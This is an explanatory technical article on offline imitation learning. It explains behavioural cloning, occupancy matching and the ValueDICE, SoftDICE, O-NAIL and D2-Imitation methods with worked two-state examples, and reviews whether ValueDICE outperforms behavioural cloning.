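# Offline imitation learning without adversarial training: ValueDICE, DemoDICE and inverse soft-Q learning

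## Learning from recorded demonstrations, and what matching occupancy adds

In imitation learning, a machine learns a task from examples of an expert doing it. Roboticists and developers of self-driving cars use it because showing a machine how to grasp a cup is often easier than writing a numerical score for good grasping. The learner starts from expert data, which records the states the expert was in, the actions it took and the states that came next. In offline imitation learning, the learner has only this data and sometimes supplementary data, which are further recordings of lower or unknown quality. It cannot question the expert or perform a rollout, which means running its current behaviour in the environment to collect new data.

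The simplest offline method is behavioural cloning (BC), which uses supervised learning on the recordings to predict the expert's action from the state. Since 2019 researchers have proposed alternatives, including ValueDICE, DemoDICE and IQ-Learn, which try to match how often the expert visits each state and takes each action there. Researchers disagree about whether these methods beat BC on the same recordings.

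### Policies, Q-functions and soft Q-functions

The standard formal setting is the Markov decision process, which consists of states s, actions a, a distribution p₀ over starting states, transition probabilities p(s'|s,a), a reward r(s,a) and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state, and a reward received t steps from now is multiplied by γ^t. Reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards (the return), usually by trial and error. In imitation learning, the process is the same, but the learner never observes the reward.

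The Q-function of a policy, Q(s,a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. Several of the newer methods use a variant, the soft Q-function, which comes from maximum-entropy reinforcement learning. There the policy earns a bonus for randomness as well as reward. The soft value of a state under policy π is

V(s) = E[Q(s,a) − log π(a|s)], with a drawn from π,

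and the soft Q-function satisfies Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γE[V(s')]. When the actions are discrete, the best policy for a given reward has a closed form, which Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, make the starting point of their method:

π(a|s) = exp Q(s,a) / Σ exp Q(s,a'), and V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s,a'),

where both sums run over all actions a'. Two actions with soft Q-values of 1 and 0, for instance, receive probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. The soft value of the state is log(e + 1), or about 1.31, higher than the value of the better action because of the entropy bonus. So one function fixes the whole policy, and under that policy every action keeps some probability, however small.

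### Behavioural cloning and compounding error

BC picks the policy that minimises the average of −log π(a|s) over the expert's state-action pairs. This objective does not include the transition probabilities. Training is stable and takes little compute, and the method works as intended in the recorded states, but problems arise in states missing from the recordings.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the classic statement. Suppose a task lasts T steps, each step costs between 0 and 1, and the cloned policy disagrees with the expert with probability ε on the states the expert visits. Then its total cost J obeys

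J(π) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε.

One factor of T comes from the number of steps at which a mistake can happen. The other arises because a single mistake can carry the learner into states absent from its training data, where it may keep making mistakes until the task ends. With ε at 1% and T at 100, the bound allows an extra cost of 100, which is the most that any policy could incur. Some problems produce this quadratic growth, so a sharper analysis cannot remove it in general.

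*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) gives a driving example. A driver who is braking now was nearly always braking a moment ago, so a cloned policy that receives the previous action as input learns to repeat it. This works very well on recorded data, but on the road one mistaken touch of the brake becomes the input to the next decision, and the car keeps braking.

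Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger as the remedy. The learner acts, the expert labels the states it reaches with the correct actions, and the learner continues training on the enlarged dataset. The extra cost then grows as uTε, where u is the largest extra cost that one wrong action can cause if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. DAgger needs rollouts and an expert to label them, so it cannot be used offline.

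Later theory gives conditions under which BC avoids the quadratic bound. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analyse BC with the logarithmic loss given above, assuming that the policy class contains the expert. If the expert is deterministic and the policy uses the same parameters at every time step, the shortfall in return grows linearly with the horizon when the reward at each step is at most 1. If the total reward has a fixed ceiling, the shortfall does not grow with the horizon. In their experiments on Walker2d, a simulated walking robot, and the Atari game BeamRider, the normalised shortfall of cloned policies likewise did not rise as the tasks grew longer. The growth becomes quadratic again if the policy uses separate parameters for each time step, and it can also be quadratic if the expert is stochastic.

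Continuous actions can make imitation harder still. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) constructs control problems in which the expert is smooth and deterministic and the system damps out disturbances by itself, yet any smooth, deterministic imitator has an execution error exponentially larger, in the horizon, than its error on the expert's own states. Foster and colleagues' guarantee does not help here because it requires estimating the expert more accurately than any learner can for deterministic policies over continuous actions. The lower bound applies to worst cases, and the Walker2d result shows that a familiar benchmark need not be one.

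For offline imitation, the scope of this result matters more than its rate. It holds for every algorithm that learns from expert data alone, including inverse reinforcement learning (inferring a reward from behaviour) without interaction. Changing BC's loss therefore cannot remove the problem by itself. Simchowitz and colleagues find that more complex policies, such as ones that commit to several actions at a time, can avoid the problem in their construction, and that plain BC works if the expert data are spread widely enough.

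### The occupancy measure

BC compares actions one state at a time. The alternative is to compare whole patterns of behaviour, and for that one needs the occupancy measure, the discounted share of time a policy spends in each state-action pair:

d^π(s,a) = (1 − γ) Σ γ^t P(s_t = s, a_t = a), summed over t = 0, 1, 2, …

The factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to one. Some papers leave it out, including the one that introduced GAIL, the adversarial method described below.

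A small example of this has two states, 1 and 2, and two actions, stay and switch, which always do what their names suggest. Every run starts in state 1, and γ = 0.5. The expert switches once and then stays in state 2 forever. Its first action has weight 0.5 and all later actions together have weight 0.5, so its occupancy is 0.5 on (1, switch) and 0.5 on (2, stay). The learner switches with probability 0.8 and stays with probability 0.2 whenever it is in state 1, and always stays once it reaches state 2.

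| State and action | Expert | Learner |
|---|---|---|
| (1, switch) | 0.5 | 0.444 |
| (1, stay) | 0 | 0.111 |
| (2, stay) | 0.5 | 0.444 |
| (2, switch) | 0 | 0 |

Not every table of shares that add up to one belongs to a policy. Time spent in a state has to come from somewhere, either from starting there or from moving in, and the Bellman flow constraint expresses this:

Σ_a d(s,a) = (1 − γ)p₀(s) + γ Σ p(s|s',a') d(s',a'), with d ≥ 0,

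where the sum on the right runs over all pairs (s',a'). For the learner in state 1, the left side is 0.444 + 0.111 = 0.556. The right side is 0.5 for starting there plus half of the 0.111 it spends staying, which comes to the same. Any d that satisfies the constraint belongs to exactly one policy, and dividing d(s,a) by the total for the state recovers it, as Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Observation*, set out in their survey. One can therefore search over occupancy measures in place of policies. The constraint is linear in d, which makes many of these searches much easier.

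The occupancy measure also determines the return for any reward, because the return equals Σ d(s,a)r(s,a) divided by 1 − γ. If the hidden reward were 1 for each step of staying in state 2, the expert would collect 1 and the learner 0.89. A learner that matches the expert's occupancy exactly gets the expert's return under every reward, without needing to know which one the expert was optimizing.

### Matching occupancy as reinforcement learning

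A common measure of the mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(d^π‖d^E) = E[log(d^π(s,a)/d^E(s,a))], with (s,a) drawn from d^π,

where d^E is the expert's occupancy. Splitting each occupancy into a share for the state and a probability for the action shows what it adds to BC. The divergence becomes the KL between the learner's and the expert's state distributions, plus the average disagreement over actions in the states *the learner* visits. BC has no term for the states, and it averages the disagreement over the states *the expert* visits. Both objectives reach their minimum at the same policy if the policy class contains the expert and data are unlimited. They part company over errors, because BC counts a mistake by how often the expert was in that state, and occupancy matching also counts where the mistake leads.

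Minimising this divergence is a reinforcement learning problem in disguise. Flip the sign, and replace the average over d^π by a discounted sum along the learner's trajectories:

−KL(d^π‖d^E) = (1 − γ) E[Σ γ^t log(d^E(s_t,a_t)/d^π(s_t,a_t))].

This is the return of π, up to the factor 1 − γ, for the reward log(d^E/d^π). The reward is positive where the expert goes more often than the learner and negative where the expert goes less often. It can be called a pseudo-reward because it stands in for a reward that nobody has specified. Unlike an ordinary reward, it depends on the policy. The learner can still treat the current ratio as fixed for a small update, because occupancies always sum to one, which makes the extra term in the gradient zero. After the update, the ratio no longer matches the new policy.

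*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) introduced GAIL, which gets its training signal from a classifier called the discriminator. At each round, the current policy runs in the environment, and the discriminator h is trained to give high values to the expert's pairs and low values to the learner's. (Ho and Ermon use the opposite orientation, which is equivalent.) A perfect discriminator would output d^E/(d^E + d^π), so log h − log(1 − h) is exactly the log density ratio. The policy is then updated to increase its reward from the discriminator. Half of the discriminator's training data must come from d^π, which changes with every policy update, so GAIL keeps needing new rollouts. This change also makes training unstable. *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (2025) attributes the instability to training the discriminator on a shifting set of samples,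 which produces high-variance rewards; if the discriminator separates the two sets perfectly, the policy updates become arbitrary. *C-GAIL* (2024) models the policy and discriminator as one dynamical system and aims to damp the resulting oscillations in returns.

The original form of GAIL minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL, and uses a slightly different reward from the log ratio, but it alternates in the same way. It needs many environment samples. Ho and Ermon report that imitation took about as many as it had taken to train the experts by reinforcement learning from the true reward.

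Their comparison with BC does not separate the benefit of interaction from the benefit of the objective, because GAIL learned online and BC offline. Over nine simulated control tasks, GAIL nearly always did better. On the Humanoid task, BC never passed 60% of the expert's performance, while GAIL matched the expert. The exception was Reacher, where BC needed less expert data. Spencer and colleagues later found that naive BC solves the commonly used benchmarks well when nothing restricts the policy class. They conclude that these tasks are too easy to show compounding error at all. Much of the later evidence for offline methods comes from the same family of simulated robots, and a good score there is weak evidence of how well a method handles drift.

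### Coverage

In the two-state example, the KL divergence from learner to expert is infinite because it includes the log ratio log(0.111/0): the learner puts a share of 0.111 on (1, stay), where the expert has zero. In the reinforcement learning view, the pseudo-reward is about 0.12 on each of the expert's two pairs and minus infinity on (1, stay). For the same learner, BC's loss is only 0.11, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence, in Ho and Ermon's scaling, is about 0.08.

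The KL is infinite because the expert data lack an action that the learner takes, so it doesn't measure harm. The learner takes this action in a state the data include, and then it gets another chance. It never enters a state outside the data, and it loses a ninth of the return under the reward suggested earlier. Such gaps in the data are routine. Every policy of the soft-Q form above gives some probability to every action, so it has infinite KL to any deterministic expert. Finite recordings of a large environment make the problem worse. As Ho and Ermon point out, most of the expert's occupancy will appear to be exactly zero, and exact matching would forbid the learner to go anywhere the recordings don't show. In the ValueDICE paper, *Imitation Learning via Off-Policy Distribution Matching*, Kostrikov, Nachum and Tompson (2019) avoid the problem by assuming in a footnote that the log ratio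 is bounded.

Coverage requires the recorded data to include the state-action pairs that the target policy would visit. *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Imitation Learning via Offline Data Without Great Coverage* (Chang, Uehara and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two strengths of this condition, writing ρ for the distribution of the recorded data. Global coverage requires the ratio d^π/ρ to be bounded for every policy π, while partial coverage requires only that d^E/ρ be bounded for the expert. In the two-state example, suppose recordings of the 0.8 learner are added as supplementary data. Those recordings alone cover the expert, with a ratio of 0.5/0.444 = 1.125 on both of its pairs. They do not give global coverage, because a policy that switches back from state 2 would visit a pair that is not in the recordings.

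Expert data cover the expert's behaviour but don't show what follows a mistake, which supplementary data can. MILO, a method by Chang and colleagues, fits a model of the environment to the supplementary data, penalises the learner for going where the model is uncertain, and matches the expert inside the model. In one test on Humanoid, they had 100 state-action pairs from an expert that scored 3248 and a million samples from a policy that averaged 1505. MILO imitated the expert successfully, while BC failed both on the expert pairs alone and on the two datasets together. This result was offline, since the only rollouts took place in the learned model. It supports using extra data with partial coverage more strongly than it supports any particular objective, because BC cannot use transitions at all.

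### No rollouts, no explicit reward, no saddle point

A method can be offline, reward-free or non-adversarial without being the other two, though writers often use all three terms together to describe the newer methods.

*No rollouts* means that training uses only recordings. *No explicit reward* means that the algorithm never fits a separate reward function or discriminator whose output is then passed to a reinforcement learner. *No saddle point* means that the objective does not involve maximising over one function while minimising over another, as GAIL does with its policy and discriminator. The alternating updates used to search for a saddle point are a source of instability whether or not the data are fixed.

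| Method | Rollouts | Explicit reward | Saddle point |
|---|---|---|---|
| BC | None | None | No |
| GAIL | Required | From the discriminator | Yes |
| MILO | Only in a learned model | Learned cost function | Yes |
| ValueDICE | Optional | None | Yes |
| IQ-Learn | Optional | None in training; recoverable from Q | No, for discrete actions |

All three properties are reasons to prefer a newer method to GAIL, but not to BC, which has always had them.

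In ValueDICE, Kostrikov and colleagues use a change of variables to remove every average over the learner's own occupancy. This removes the need for rollouts and a separate reward, but the objective is still a maximum over policies of a minimum over a value-like function, as in adversarial training. Garg and colleagues list ValueDICE among the offline algorithms in their comparison. Chang and colleagues object that in practice it used online interaction and a growing store of the learner's own experience, which may eventually have supplied global coverage. Their objection applies to the training runs behind the published scores, not to the objective, which does fit the offline label.

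## ValueDICE: matching occupancy without new rollouts

GAIL needs new rollouts after every update because its pseudo-reward, log(d^E/d^π), depends on which states and actions the current policy visits. Discriminator-Actor-Critic (DAC), a related method, stores the learner's past experience in a replay buffer and trains the discriminator on samples from it. DAC needs far fewer rollouts, but its discriminator compares the expert with a mixture of old policies, so the learner may not match the expert. Kostrikov and colleagues designed ValueDICE to minimize the original KL divergence without needing samples from the current policy.

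### Rewriting the divergence

They start from the Donsker–Varadhan formula, which turns the KL divergence into a minimisation problem:

−KL(d^π‖d^E) = min over x of log E_E[exp x(s,a)] − E_π[x(s,a)].

Here E_E is an average over pairs drawn from d^E, E_π is an average over pairs drawn from d^π, and x is any function that assigns a number to each pair. Setting the derivative with respect to x(s,a) to zero gives

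d^E(s,a) exp x(s,a) / E_E[exp x] = d^π(s,a),

so the best x is log(d^π/d^E) plus a constant. The constant drops out because it adds the same amount to both terms. Without it, the log term is log Σ d^π(s,a) = log 1 = 0, and what remains is −E_π[log(d^π/d^E)], which is minus the KL divergence.

The best x is therefore the pseudo-reward with its sign flipped. One could pass the pseudo-reward to a reinforcement learner, as GAIL does, but estimating E_π[x] would still require rollouts. The formula is useful because x appears in that average without a logarithm or exponential.

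Nachum, Chow and colleagues (2019), in *DualDICE*, had already found a way to remove such an average, for a different purpose. They wanted to estimate how well a new policy would perform from recordings of other policies, as one might in medicine, where trying out a policy is risky. Knowing the density ratio d^π/d^D, where d^D is the distribution of the recordings, one can reweight the recorded rewards to get the new policy's average reward. Earlier estimators of this ratio needed the probabilities with which the recorded policy had chosen its actions. DualDICE doesn't need them. Its starting point is

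min over x of ½E_D[x²] − E_π[x].

At each pair this is ½d^D x² − d^π x, which is smallest at x = d^π/d^D. To remove the average over d^π, Nachum and colleagues write x in terms of another function ν:

x(s,a) = ν(s,a) − B^πν(s,a), where B^πν(s,a) = γE[ν(s',a')],

with s' the next state and a' an action that π would take there. This loses nothing, since every bounded x has such a ν: it is the Q-function of π when x is the reward.

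### The telescoping sum

Write ν_t for the expected value of ν at step t when π chooses the actions. The average over d^π is a discounted sum over time steps, so

E_π[ν − B^πν] = (1 − γ)[(ν₀ − γν₁) + γ(ν₁ − γν₂) + γ²(ν₂ − γν₃) + …] = (1 − γ)ν₀.

Every term after ν₀ appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so these terms cancel. Stopping after T steps leaves a remainder of γ^T ν_T inside the brackets, which vanishes as T grows because ν is bounded. This leaves only ν₀ = E[ν(s₀,a₀)] to estimate, where s₀ is a starting state and a₀ is an action drawn from π. The estimate requires a sample of starting states and the policy, but no rollouts.

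The two-state example confirms this. For the expert, which switches once and then stays, the occupancy is 0.5 on (1, switch) and 0.5 on (2, stay). The two pairs contribute

0.5[ν(1, switch) − 0.5ν(2, stay)] + 0.5[ν(2, stay) − 0.5ν(2, stay)].

The terms in ν(2, stay) have coefficients −0.25 and +0.25, so they cancel and leave 0.5·ν(1, switch). The other side of the identity is also 0.5·ν(1, switch), because 1 − γ is 0.5 and the only starting pair is (1, switch).

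Putting the substitution into the Donsker–Varadhan formula gives the ValueDICE objective:

J(π,ν) = log E_E[exp(ν(s,a) − B^πν(s,a))] − (1 − γ)E[ν(s₀,a₀)].

For a fixed policy, the minimum of the ValueDICE objective over ν is −KL(d^π‖d^E). Kostrikov and colleagues also tried a variant based on the f-divergence form of the KL used in earlier DICE work, but report that it performed poorly in their initial experiments.

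ValueDICE still needs coverage. Nachum and colleagues assume that the ratio d^π/d^D is bounded wherever the target policy goes. This is plausible when many different policies produced the recordings, but ValueDICE divides by the expert's occupancy alone. For the learner that stays in state 1 with probability 0.2, the starting-state term of J contains −0.1·ν(1, stay), but the log term does not contain ν(1, stay), because the expert never stays in state 1 and never returns there. Minimising over ν can therefore raise ν(1, stay) without limit and send J to minus infinity. This is correct, since the KL divergence is infinite here. With a neural network, regularisation and limited training keep ν finite, so its value at pairs the expert never visits depends on the regularisation and on how the network generalises.

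### How ν guides the policy

When ν is optimal for the current policy, it satisfies

ν(s,a) = log(d^π(s,a)/d^E(s,a)) + γE[ν(s',a')].

This is the equation for a Q-function whose reward is log(d^π/d^E), the negative of the pseudo-reward. So ν is high for actions that lead the learner to state-action pairs it visits more often than the expert does. To imitate better, the policy should choose actions with low ν.

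A numerical example needs full coverage, so suppose the expert is now the policy that switches with probability 0.8, and the learner switches with probability 0.9. Both always stay in state 2.

| State and action | Expert | Learner | log(d^π/d^E) | ν |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, switch) | 0.444 | 0.474 | 0.064 | 0.127 |
| (1, stay) | 0.111 | 0.053 | −0.747 | −0.726 |
| (2, stay) | 0.444 | 0.474 | 0.064 | 0.127 |

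The log term of J is zero, and the starting-state term is −0.5(0.9 × 0.127 − 0.1 × 0.726) = −0.021. J is therefore exactly minus the KL divergence between the two occupancies, even though the calculation takes no average over the learner's occupancy. In state 1, staying has a much lower ν than switching, so a policy update correctly makes the learner stay more often.

This is why ValueDICE needs no separate reinforcement learner. An ordinary method would estimate the pseudo-reward, fit a Q-function to it, and then improve the policy. ValueDICE replaces the first two steps by fitting ν, and updates the policy using the gradient of the same objective J. It trains two networks, one for the policy and one for ν.

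The problem is nevertheless still a max-min problem:

max over π, min over ν, of J(π,ν).

The minimisation finds the divergence for the current policy, and the maximisation changes the policy to reduce it. The gradient for π is correct only if ν is close to its optimum, but Kostrikov and colleagues alternate small updates of the two, as GAIL does. They set the policy's learning rate a hundred times lower than ν's and penalise large gradients in the ν network. IQ-Learn later removed the saddle point for discrete actions.

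### Changes for finite data

In practice, ValueDICE estimates the averages in J from small random batches, which biases the gradients. J takes the logarithm of an average over expert pairs, and the expected logarithm of a batch average differs from the logarithm of the full average. The exponential adds a second bias because it contains B^πν, an average over next states and actions that ValueDICE estimates from one recorded next state and one sampled action. Suppose that ν(s,a) is 0 and that γν(s',a') is equally likely to be 1 or −1. The exponent should be 0 and its exponential 1, but the single-sample estimate averages (e + 1/e)/2, or about 1.54. In a deterministic environment, only the sampled action adds noise.

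The square in DualDICE's objective causes a similar bias, which DualDICE removes with an identity from convex analysis, ½y² = max over ζ of (yζ − ½ζ²). The right-hand side is linear in y, so a single sample gives an unbiased estimate, but another function, ζ, must be trained against ν. Kostrikov and colleagues considered such a remedy unnecessary for ValueDICE. They also tried moving averages to reduce the bias from the logarithm, found a negligible effect, and kept the biased gradients.

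Kostrikov and colleagues also treat every state in a recording as the start of its own trajectory, because discounting gives late steps very little weight. With γ = 0.99, step 500 has less than 1% of the first step's weight. They argue that this change leaves the best policy the same, since an expert should act expertly from any starting state. But it changes the relative weight of mistakes for a learner that cannot match the expert exactly. The starting-state term also now involves the learner's actions in every recorded expert state, rather than only in the first state of each recording.

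The most consequential change is an optional one. Expert data may be few and lack diversity, so Kostrikov and colleagues mix in samples from a replay buffer with distribution d^RB:

J_mix(π,ν) = log E_mix[exp(ν − B^πν)] − (1 − α)(1 − γ)E[ν(s₀,a₀)] − αE_RB[ν − B^πν],

where the first average is over (1 − α)d^E + αd^RB. They use α = 0.1. The minimum over ν is now minus the KL divergence between two mixtures, (1 − α)d^π + αd^RB and (1 − α)d^E + αd^RB. The buffer gives ν something to learn from outside the expert's states, so the learner can find out which actions lead back after a mistake.

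The mixture also makes the divergence finite wherever the buffer covers the learner. If the buffer in the original two-state example holds the 0.8 learner's own experience, the ratio at (1, stay) changes from 0.111/0 to 0.111/0.0111 = 10. The divergence between the mixtures is then about 0.16, whereas the original divergence was infinite.

The published algorithm starts with an empty buffer and fills it with rollouts of the current policy, so this version of ValueDICE is an online method. The formula also allows a buffer filled with supplementary data.

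### The original experiments

Kostrikov and colleagues first tested ValueDICE on a small artificial environment whose states form a ring, where the learner can move one step clockwise or anticlockwise. The expert data covered only states 0, 1 and 2. ValueDICE learned a policy that heads for states 1 and 2 from anywhere on the ring and then alternates between them. Kostrikov and colleagues say BC would fail to do this because it learns only from the observed expert data.

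But ValueDICE could not have learned this from expert data alone either. If a state appears neither in the recordings nor among the starting states, the unmixed objective doesn't depend on what the policy does there. The information about the rest of the ring must have come from other data, which Kostrikov and colleagues don't describe for this experiment. The most likely source is the replay buffer, since their algorithm collects rollouts and mixes them in. In that case, the experiment shows that ValueDICE can use transitions to learn how to return to the expert's states, but not that it can do so offline, and BC did not have the same information. In a further test with a stochastic expert, the environment was small enough to calculate the true KL divergence, which fell during training.

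The main experiments used robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator and the expert data from the GAIL paper. All the ValueDICE runs in these experiments were online, with four updates for each environment step. Kostrikov and colleagues measured the average return over ten episodes after every 1,000 steps, and repeated each run with ten random seeds.

With one expert trajectory, ValueDICE did as well as DAC or better on every task except Walker2d, where it converged to a slightly worse policy. BC usually failed to recover the expert's performance. With ten trajectories, ValueDICE again did well and learned faster than DAC on all tasks, but BC also matched the expert. GAIL made no progress within the number of steps allowed, which fits its known need for many more samples. These results support the claim that ValueDICE needs fewer rollouts than other online methods. They provide little evidence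 about offline learning, since ValueDICE had access to the environment and BC did not.

The only offline evidence is a comparison in the appendix, where Kostrikov and colleagues trained ValueDICE on one expert trajectory, without the replay mixture or any new transitions, and gave BC the same regularisation as ValueDICE's policy. ValueDICE did better. This is the fairer comparison, but it covers only one amount of data. The advantage is also surprising, because ValueDICE had no transitions away from the expert's path to learn from, and Li and Xu (2022), in *Rethinking ValueDice*, connect the offline method to BC.

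### Objections to the objective

Sun, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *SoftDICE for Imitation Learning*, object to the biased gradients, the replay mixture and the substitution. They criticize the mixture because the divergence between the mixtures is at most 1 − α times the original one, so making it small does not guarantee that the learner matches the expert. This is true for a learner that ends up near the minimum, as the drop from infinity to 0.16 illustrates, but not at the exact minimum. The two mixtures contain the same share of the same buffer, so they are equal only if d^π and d^E are equal. If the policy class contains the expert, the optimum is therefore still at d^π = d^E.

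Sun and colleagues' criticism of the substitution applies to episodes that end. If an episode lasts T steps and the sum stops there, the average over d^π differs from the starting-state term by (1 − γ)γ^T E[ν(s_T,a_T)]. They trace this to a hidden assumption that the learner's process is ergodic, meaning roughly that it keeps returning to all its states. But the derivation in DualDICE requires only a bounded ν, a discount factor below 1 and a process that never ends. In the two-state example, the identity held even though the expert never goes back to state 1.

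Real episodes end, for instance when a simulated robot falls over. The usual treatment, which ValueDICE adopts, sends the robot to an absorbing state where it remains forever. Sun and colleagues reply that ν can be nonzero there, so the bias remains. They are right if the data stop when the episode does. If the data include the later steps in the absorbing state, each step contributes a discounted (1 − γ)ν, and these contributions add up to exactly the missing amount. The bias therefore depends on how the code handles endings, and its size varies greatly with episode length. With γ = 0.99, the factor γ^T is about 0.00004 for an episode of 1,000 steps and 0.6 for a robot that falls after 50.

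SoftDICE replaces the KL divergence with the Earth-Mover distance, the least amount of work it takes to reshape one distribution into another when moving probability further costs more. Its objective is

min over π, max over f, of E_E[f − B^πf] − (1 − γ)E[f(s₀,a₀)],

where f plays the part of ν and may not change too steeply from one pair to the next. Without logarithms and exponentials, the batch estimates of these averages are unbiased. SoftDICE also sets the next value to zero when an episode ends, which removes the leftover term, and rewards the policy for randomness in the expert's states. It uses no replay buffer in its offline form. But it is still a saddle-point problem, with f maximising what π minimises.

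In an offline test with a single trajectory, SoftDICE reached expert performance on the simulated robots Ant, HalfCheetah and Hopper in fewer than 50,000 updates. ValueDICE, run without the replay mixture, lost much of its performance on Ant and HalfCheetah as training went on. BC failed on all the tasks. No method reached expert performance on Walker2d with one trajectory, but SoftDICE did when given more. Sun and colleagues suggest that biased gradients may have caused ValueDICE's decline. They tuned SoftDICE's entropy weight, to 0.2 on Ant and 0.01 elsewhere, but ran ValueDICE with its published settings.

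Their own follow-up experiment on Ant suggests another explanation. When they removed the entropy bonus from SoftDICE, its performance fell much as ValueDICE's had, even though its gradients still did not involve the logarithm and the exponential. The bias therefore cannot be the only cause of such a decline, and may not be the main one. Adding an entropy bonus to ValueDICE did not prevent its decline, so the benefit seems to depend on how the bonus combines with the rest of the objective. SoftDICE again did better on Ant and HalfCheetah in a separate online comparison, where both methods used the replay mixture with α = 0.1.

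### Replacing the adversarial policy update

ValueDICE also has to change its policy slowly, because its pseudo-reward may point in the wrong direction after a large update. Arenz and Neumann (2020), in *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods*, propose an update that they say avoids this restriction. They call the offline version O-NAIL. Let π̃ be the current policy. They keep the ratio fixed at π̃ and penalise the new policy π for moving away from it, with the reward

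log(d^E(s,a)/d^π̃(s,a)) + log π̃(a|s) − log π(a|s).

They argue that the average of this reward under π is a lower bound on −KL(d^π‖d^E), with equality when π = π̃. If so, any policy that raises the bound also reduces the divergence, however large the step. O-NAIL solves ValueDICE's inner problem for ν with π̃ held fixed, then updates the policy in each state by maximising the average of −ν + log π̃ − log π. The exact solution is proportional to π̃·exp(−ν). The maximisation and minimisation no longer share an objective, so there is no saddle point, but each round still includes ValueDICE's ratio estimation.

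However, the bound can fail because the reward above gives the penalty too little weight. The argument relies on the divergence between whole trajectories, which makes the penalty 1/(1 − γ) times the per-step average used in that reward. In the two-state example, suppose the expert switches with probability 0.5 and the learner with probability 0.2. If the learner jumps to 0.95, the supposed bound rises from −0.23 to −0.03, but the KL divergence gets worse, from 0.23 to 0.30. Multiplying the penalty by 1/(1 − γ), which is 2 here, restores the bound. At γ = 0.99 the factor would be 100, and the policy would have to move in small steps again.

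The proof also assumes that the estimate of ν is exact and that the policy improves in every state. In their experiments, Arenz and Neumann updated the policy only in the expert's states. Any practical gain from O-NAIL therefore has to be shown by experiment.

The offline tests compared O-NAIL with ValueDICE on Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Ant, using up to 50 expert trajectories of 1,000 steps each. Both methods started from a policy trained by BC. O-NAIL appeared to clearly outperform ValueDICE. On HalfCheetah, its best setting used 1,000 updates of ν and 10,000 of the policy per round, compared with 5 and 1 for ValueDICE, so the two methods do work differently.

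Arenz and Neumann stress that they were not trying to show a practical advantage. They used no regularisation, which might have improved both methods. When training started from a random policy with the same settings, O-NAIL failed to learn, while ValueDICE did about as well as before. They attribute this failure to a lack of overlap. If two distributions share hardly any state-action pairs, updating an estimate of their ratio many times produces sharp boundaries with no useful gradient. Starting from a BC policy provides the overlap, so in these tests O-NAIL works as a way to refine a cloned policy.

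### Dependence on the source of the demonstrations

Kostrikov and colleagues took all the expert data for their MuJoCo experiments from the GAIL paper, whose experts were trained with a reinforcement learning algorithm called TRPO. Sun, Devlin and colleagues (2021), in *Deterministic and Discriminative Imitation (D2-Imitation)*, ran ValueDICE online on HalfCheetah with 20 trajectories from experts trained with TRPO or one of three other standard algorithms, SAC, DDPG and TD3. ValueDICE learned efficiently from the TRPO data and did worse with the others. On the DDPG data it improved at first, levelled off after 50,000 steps and never reached the expert's performance.

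One possible reason is that DDPG and TD3 produce deterministic experts. A learner with a stochastic policy then has infinite KL divergence from the expert, as in the two-state example. But ValueDICE also had trouble with SAC experts, which are stochastic like TRPO ones, so determinism cannot explain everything. Sun and colleagues noticed that the SAC expert on HalfCheetah mostly applies nearly the maximum torque in one direction or the other, which is hard for the usual policy network to reproduce. The TRPO data also came from ValueDICE's code repository, so the published settings may suit that data best. A single environment is not enough to tell these explanations apart.

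D2-Imitation, their alternative, drops the density ratio. It trains a classifier once to distinguish the expert's actions from random ones in the expert's states. The classifier then sorts each new state-action pair from a rollout into an expert buffer or a non-expert buffer. Pairs in the expert buffer get a reward of 1 and all others get 0, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains a deterministic policy on both buffers. Because the classifier stays fixed, there is no saddle point. In the HalfCheetah comparison, D2-Imitation performed more consistently across the four sources than ValueDICE. But it needs rollouts, which ValueDICE was designed to do without. It is also not an independent check on ValueDICE, because Mingfei Sun is the lead author of both SoftDICE and D2-Imitation.

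## Does ValueDICE beat behavioural cloning offline?

The original ValueDICE paper compared ValueDICE with behavioural cloning (BC) offline only once, using a single expert trajectory, and ValueDICE performed better. Li, Xu, Yu and Luo repeated the comparison and found that BC does about as well once its network is regularised. They also give theoretical reasons to expect the two methods to give the same results when the learner has only expert data.

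### What the lower bound rules out

Li and Xu begin with a theorem that Xu and others had proved in 2021. Suppose the expert data consist of m state-action pairs drawn independently from the expert's occupancy, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and there are |S| states. For any offline algorithm, there is some environment and some deterministic expert for which the learner's return falls short, with high probability, by at least the order of

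min(1/(1−γ), |S|/((1−γ)²m)).

In the hard environments, a wrong action sends the learner over a cliff, to a state where it earns nothing forever, and the right action sends it to a new state chosen at random. Some of these random states will be missing from the expert data. A state that takes up a share q of the expert's time is absent from all m samples with probability (1 − q)^m, so it adds q(1 − q)^m to the chance of meeting an unrecorded state at a given step. This contribution is largest when q is about 1/m, and |S| such states give a total chance of order |S|/m.

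In a state missing from the data, the learner can only guess. About 1/(1−γ) steps contribute significantly to the discounted return, and a wrong guess can reduce the return by up to 1/(1−γ), which gives the second term. The first term is the most return the learner can lose. With 10 states and γ = 0.99, and ignoring constants, the bound stays at its maximum of 100 up to 1,000 samples and falls to 10 at 10,000.

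BC has a guarantee of the same order, up to logarithmic factors, so it is nearly minimax optimal, meaning no offline algorithm has a much better worst case. As Li and Xu point out, this doesn't make BC the best method for any particular task. Another algorithm could beat it on every familiar benchmark and still have the same worst case. *Markov Balance Satisfaction Improves Performance in Strictly Batch Offline Imitation Learning* (2024) claims gains of this kind for a method that adds a balance condition on the Markov process to BC. Using expert data alone, the method reportedly matched or greatly outperformed the best existing algorithms on classic control and MuJoCo tasks.

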